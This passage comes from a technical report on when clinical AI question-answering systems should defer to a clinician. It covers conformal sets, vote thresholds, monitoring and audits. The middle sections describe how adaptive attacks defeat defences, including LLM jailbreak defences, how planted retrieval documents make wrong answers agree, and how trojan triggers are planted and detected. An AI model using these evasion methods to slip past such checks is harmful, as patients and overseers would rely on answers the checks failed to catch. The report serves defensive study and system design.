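| Key fact removed | 69.1% | 2.65 | 61.7% | 3.08 |
| Both changes | 65.1% | 2.87 | 57.0% | 3.72 |

Adding an extra answer option enlarges the prediction sets partly because a question with six options can have larger sets than one with five. The sets also grow when a key fact is removed, and this growth is more useful to a clinic because real records often lack important information.

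The GPT models never abstained in any version. For the Qwen models, human annotators reviewed 49 questions with a missing fact and judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38, but the models abstained on only five of those. GPT-4.1's prediction sets still grew when a fact was missing, so a deferral rule outside the model could detect uncertainty that the model's choice of answer did not show.

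MedAbstain also contains a real case of useless sets. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the sets for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano contained all five options on every original MedQA question. Coverage was therefore perfect, and a clinic that checked only coverage would have missed the problem. When an option to abstain was added, most of the sets contained all six. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities only for the most likely next tokens. When a model is about to explain its reasoning, the right letter may not be among them. If so, the true answer probably scored 1 on more than 10% of the calibration questions. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy also fell from 54% to 25% with the same prompt, which suggests a fault in reading the answers rather than a loss of medical knowledge.

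### A cut-off that nobody calibrated

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, chose a threshold without any of these methods. Her composite score averages three signals and subtracts the result from 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

*A* is the share of three samples that agree. *P* measures how much the reply's wording overlaps with that of replies to a rephrased question, and *C* is the share of words in the reply that also appear in the supplied documents. The software abstains if *S* is above 0.55, a threshold the paper does not link to an error rate or a cost.

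An answer passes if its three signals add up to at least 1.35, so a high value for one signal can make up for a low value for another. For example, three samples that all disagree have an agreement share of 0.33, but the answer still passes if *P* is 0.60 and *C* is 0.50. Without any documents, *C* is zero and the other two signals have to add up to at least 1.35, which makes the same cut-off stricter.

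Hintsanen tested three OpenAI models on 50 questions of five kinds. On the ten questions whose documents contradicted each other, 70% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed when only the score was used, although the models should have abstained. The models had picked one document and kept repeating its answer. Adding an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient fixed this for both models, but it also made them refuse one of the ten answerable questions. The full system takes about 22 model calls per question.

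In a second test, on 100 questions without documents, the score blocked 98% to 100% of the answers. But the test counted every answer as a failure, so software that always abstained would have achieved 100%. The composite score *S* may still be useful, since a clinic could discard the 0.55 threshold and choose another using its own labelled cases.

### Coarse scores leave few thresholds

With three samples, a clinic can only release every answer, release answers with at least two matching votes, or require unanimity. Conformal sets have the same problem. If the cut-off is 2/3, an option needs only one vote to enter the set, and the next possible cut-off, 1, lets in every option.

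More variants help only partly. The weaker model's eight variants offer these choices:

| Release if at least this many match | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight | 80% | 5.0% |
| Seven | 88% | 5.9% |
| Five | 95% | 7.7% |
| Any number | 100% | 10.0% |

If the target is 5.5%, the clinic has to stop at 80% coverage. Releasing a random half of the cases with seven matching answers would raise coverage to 84% and still meet the target on average, but few clinics would want to explain to a patient that chance decided whether a doctor saw the case. If the target is 4%, no threshold meets it.

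*API Is Enough* (2024) notes that scores based only on answer frequency cluster on a few values, and fills the gaps with two finer signals, one for the question as a whole and one for each answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues replace the whole-number count of matching answers with an expected count, which can fall between whole numbers but requires token probabilities. The model's stated confidence also fills the gaps, needs only text output, and is the only one of these signals that the clinic's eight-run design already collects.

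Breaking ties among the unanimous answers matters most, because they contain the remaining 40 errors. If 20 of those errors are among the 100 unanimous answers with the lowest average confidence, deferring these 100 as well would lower the selective error from 5% to 2.9% and reduce coverage to 70%.

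## Attackers, new kinds of cases and changed systems

A deferral threshold is reliable only while the clinic's cases and system resemble those in the pilot. If someone tampers with the inputs, patients arrive with unfamiliar conditions, or the vendor updates the model, stable answers can be wrong more often, and the software will still release them.

### Spotting manipulated inputs

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly, such as a photograph with pixel changes too small to see. These changes often depend on exact pixel values, so simplifying the image can undo them. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used this to detect attacks. They ran an image classifier on the original and on simplified copies with fewer colours or smoothed pixels, then scored each copy by adding up the differences between its predicted probabilities and the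 original's. If the original gets 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", and a simplified copy gets 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7, or 1.4 out of a possible 2.

The threshold for the feature squeezing check was set so that at most 5% of ordinary images would exceed it, which required no examples of attacks. The check detected 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on two sets of photographs, but these attackers did not know about the check. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks readily get past it.

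In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 published defences they examined, including one that checked whether predictions stayed steady under random noise. Another defence averaged predictions over random mixtures of the input with other images, much like a vote over variants. Its developers reported about 57% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.5% for the undefended model. An attack designed around the averaging cut the defended model's accuracy to 43.9%.

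Language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that attackers can learn where a defence fails by reading each response and revising their next attempt. These defences were meant to block harmful requests and hidden instructions, not to decide when to defer, but a clinic still should not expect an instability check to stop someone who can submit cases repeatedly and see which ones the software defers.

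### Planted documents can make wrong answers agree

Many systems retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question. If someone plants a page saying that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, the system may retrieve it for all eight variants of the clinic's question, and the model may answer G12D every time.

In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B five retrieved documents for each question and replaced two of them with false ones. Over ten samples, the model's answers agreed with each other more than when all five documents were clean, and their token probabilities were higher. An instability check would therefore be less likely to defer the cases with false documents.

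A model's stated confidence is not a dependable substitute for testing its stability. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a model gave its highest confidence rating to 95% of its answers with clean documents and 75% with poisoned ones. Filtering the documents for consistency can also help an attacker. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a filter that splits the documents into two groups and keeps the more coherent one. If an attacker plants several documents that agree with one another, the filter keeps those.

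Ren and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each document. Attention tended to concentrate on the poisoned documents, and the classifier detected poisoning with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93, or 0.80 to 0.88 from a single run. The classifier needs access to the model's internals. It may also do worse against other attacks, because all the poisoned documents came from one attack method.

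A clinic without that access could have the model answer from each document separately. If two of five documents were planted, the answers would then probably disagree, as long as each genuine document contains enough information to answer the question.

### When agreement gives a proof

With the right kind of noise, agreement can support a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did this for images:

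1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. Classify each copy and count the votes.
3. Abstain if the leading class's margin over the runner-up could be due to chance.
4. Otherwise, output the leading class and calculate how far someone could alter the image without changing it.

The distance in the last step is:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

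Here p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the leading class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. A perturbation of that size could change one pixel value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 100 values by 16 each.

The proof works because altering the image shifts its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. A small shift can therefore take only a limited number of votes from the leading answer. In the worst case, a shift of 0.32 lowers that answer's share from 90% to 74%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the runner-up ties with it.

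The abstention test treats votes for the top two classes like coin tosses. With 100 votes and a 0.1% significance level, a 67-33 split passes and a 66-34 split does not. At a 5% level, the same test would require all eight of the clinic's variants to agree, because a 7-1 split would fail.

If the leader passes the test, it is very probably the model's most common answer under noise, and that answer will not change for inputs within the radius. The answer can still be wrong, even when the radius is large.

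The guarantee also takes far more runs than a deferral check. If eight runs all agree, we can be 95% confident only that at least 69% of all noisy copies would get the same answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to calculate the radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls this much sampling impractical for large models that process images and text. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, one of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly, but only 49% were both labeled correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5.

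For text, researchers measure an attack by the number of words changed rather than by pixel distance. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces random words with similar ones and takes a vote over the reworded copies. Suppose a question has 20 words and each copy keeps four of them. If an attacker changes two words, 37% of the copies will keep at least one changed word. Moving all those votes from the leading answer to the runner-up would close a gap of 74 percentage points, so a 90-10 lead, which is a gap of 80 points, would survive. Three changed words could close a gap of 102 points, which is enough to overturn that lead.

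This calculation assumes that the attacker's change does not affect copies in which the software replaced the words the attacker changed. The assumption holds if the software blanks those words out, but is less certain if it uses synonyms, because the software chooses each synonym based on the attacker's word.

Even with thousands of samples, the guarantee may cover changes to very few words. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified a GPT-4o detector of harmful requests against changes to about two tokens on average.

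Such a guarantee can even be undesirable. If it covered a change from "has a penicillin allergy" to "lacks a penicillin allergy" in the strep throat question, the model would have to give the same answer to both versions and would be wrong on one of them.

### When steady answers are suspicious

In a *trojan attack*, someone who trains or supplies a model teaches it to give a chosen answer whenever a secret trigger appears. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built such a model for handwritten digits. It classified 98.9% of clean digits correctly, but answered 7 for 99.9% of digits with a small square added in the corner.

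Their check blends each incoming image with up to 100 others. For a clean 8, the model's answers vary from blend to blend, but if the 8 carries the square, the model keeps answering 7. The check calculates the entropy of the predicted probabilities for each blend and flags the image if the average is unusually low. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, it missed 0% to 1.9% of images with triggers, depending on the dataset and trigger.

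Blending changes what the image shows, so it is not a harmless perturbation. A model that uses the image should change its answer, so a steady answer is a warning that the model may not be using it. The same reasoning applies to removing a patient's X-ray or deleting a penicillin allergy from the question.

Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words to find triggers in text, but they tested only images. They also acknowledge that the check may miss triggers that work only on certain classes of input. If a clinic used a similar check on patient records, an answer that didn't change could mean either that the record contains a trigger or that the model isn't using the record, and both would justify an investigation.

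### New kinds of cases

Thresholds and conformal guarantees depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Suppose the clinic using the weaker model from the earlier example starts treating children, who were not in its pilot. The error rate for familiar cases comes from that example, and the figures for new cases are invented.

| | Familiar cases | New cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
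| Unanimous answers released | 640 | 120 | 760 |
| Wrong among these | 32 (5%) | 48 (40%) | 80 (10.5%) |

The selective error doubles, but the share of deferred cases rises only from 20% to 24%. Conformal sets have the same weakness. If they contain the right answer for 90% of familiar cases and 70% of new ones, their overall coverage falls to 86%.

An error rate of 40% among unanimous answers is plausible for unfamiliar cases, given the earlier gap between MedQA and expert-level questions. The value of semantic entropy also varied widely between specialties. But these results come from comparing different sets of questions at one time, so they cannot show how quickly a score deteriorates as a clinic's patients change.

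A specialist's review suggests why a model can be consistently wrong on such cases. D'Amario and colleagues asked a paediatric endocrinologist to examine 12 wrong answers from HuatuoGPT-o1 where the model had never preferred the textbook explanation to its own. Only two contained false statements. More often, the model had overlooked a laboratory result that would have led a clinician to consider or rule out particular options. If the model overlooks the same result on every run, its answers will be consistent.

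Combining several signals may help. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined entropy, other measures of uncertainty, and geometric features. The combination was more effective than any single feature, including on two datasets unlike those used for training. But the study measured resistance to attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about deferral.

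The safest approach is to record which ages, conditions, departments and languages the pilot covered, and to defer all other cases until staff have labelled enough of them to test the threshold.

### Changes to the system

A small edit to the instructions can change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. D'Amario and colleagues ran three small medical models at temperature zero on the same 91 questions with two nearly identical prompts.

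| Model | Accuracy, first prompt | Accuracy, edited prompt | Answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 35% | 35% | 64% |
| Diabetica-o1 | 33% | 34% | 52% |
| Diabetica-7B | 30% | 32% | 70% |

HuatuoGPT-o1 changed about 33 of its 91 answers, yet its accuracy stayed the same. A fourth model, Meditron3, produced no output with the edited prompt. Changing the graphics card and its software had a similar effect on answers, as did running the same model through a different function in the same software library. In that last case, the replies started identically, but small differences later sometimes led the model to choose a different option.

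An update can change fewer answers when both versions of a system are more accurate. If each version is wrong on 5% of cases with one correct answer, their answers can differ on at most 10% of those cases. But an update can also change which errors are stable. For example, if a new model ignores the temperature setting, its answers may agree more often without being more accurate.

The clinic should therefore record the versions of the model, prompt and software, and retest the threshold whenever any of them changes. It can reuse the pilot's cases and correct answers, but it has to rerun the model, which takes 2,400 runs for 300 cases with eight variants each.

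### A monitoring routine

The clinic can also rerun those 300 cases every week, since a vendor may change a model without notice. The software should compare each answer, not just the average accuracy, with the previous week's. Some answers will change by chance, so the clinic first needs to measure how many do when the system stays the same.

The deferral rate gives a daily signal without requiring labels. If the clinic normally defers 20% of 1,000 cases a day, the number deferred will vary by chance between about 175 and 225 on 95% of days. The new patients in the example would raise it to about 240. A sudden fall also needs attention, because it could come from planted documents or from an update that makes errors more stable.

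A rise in deferrals could also come from an attack. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can alter inputs to make their system abstain often, and someone could use a similar method to overwhelm a clinic's reviewers. Xu and colleagues, who developed feature squeezing, point out that detecting failed attempts can help an operator identify malicious users. Many nearly identical deferred cases from one account would be a reason to look more closely.

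Neither the fixed cases nor the deferral rate shows how many released answers are wrong today. Staff who review deferred cases find errors only among cases where the model's answers disagreed. The only direct way to find stable errors while the system is in use is to audit a random sample of released answers. The reviewer should answer each case before seeing the model's answer.

Ten audits a day give the clinic 300 a month and add only 5% to the 200 cases staff already review daily. At the expected error rate of 5%, about 15 of the 300 answers would be wrong. The clinic could investigate if it finds 24 or more errors, which would happen by chance in about 2% of months if the error rate were still 5%. If the rate rose to 10.5%, as in the example with new patients, the audits would find at least 24 errors in more than 90% of months.

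A month is a long time to release twice as many errors, so the clinic should audit more heavily after an update or when it begins accepting new kinds of cases. If the audits find too many errors, it should defer all cases of the affected kind, or every case if it cannot identify which kind is affected, until it has tested a new threshold on newly labelled cases.
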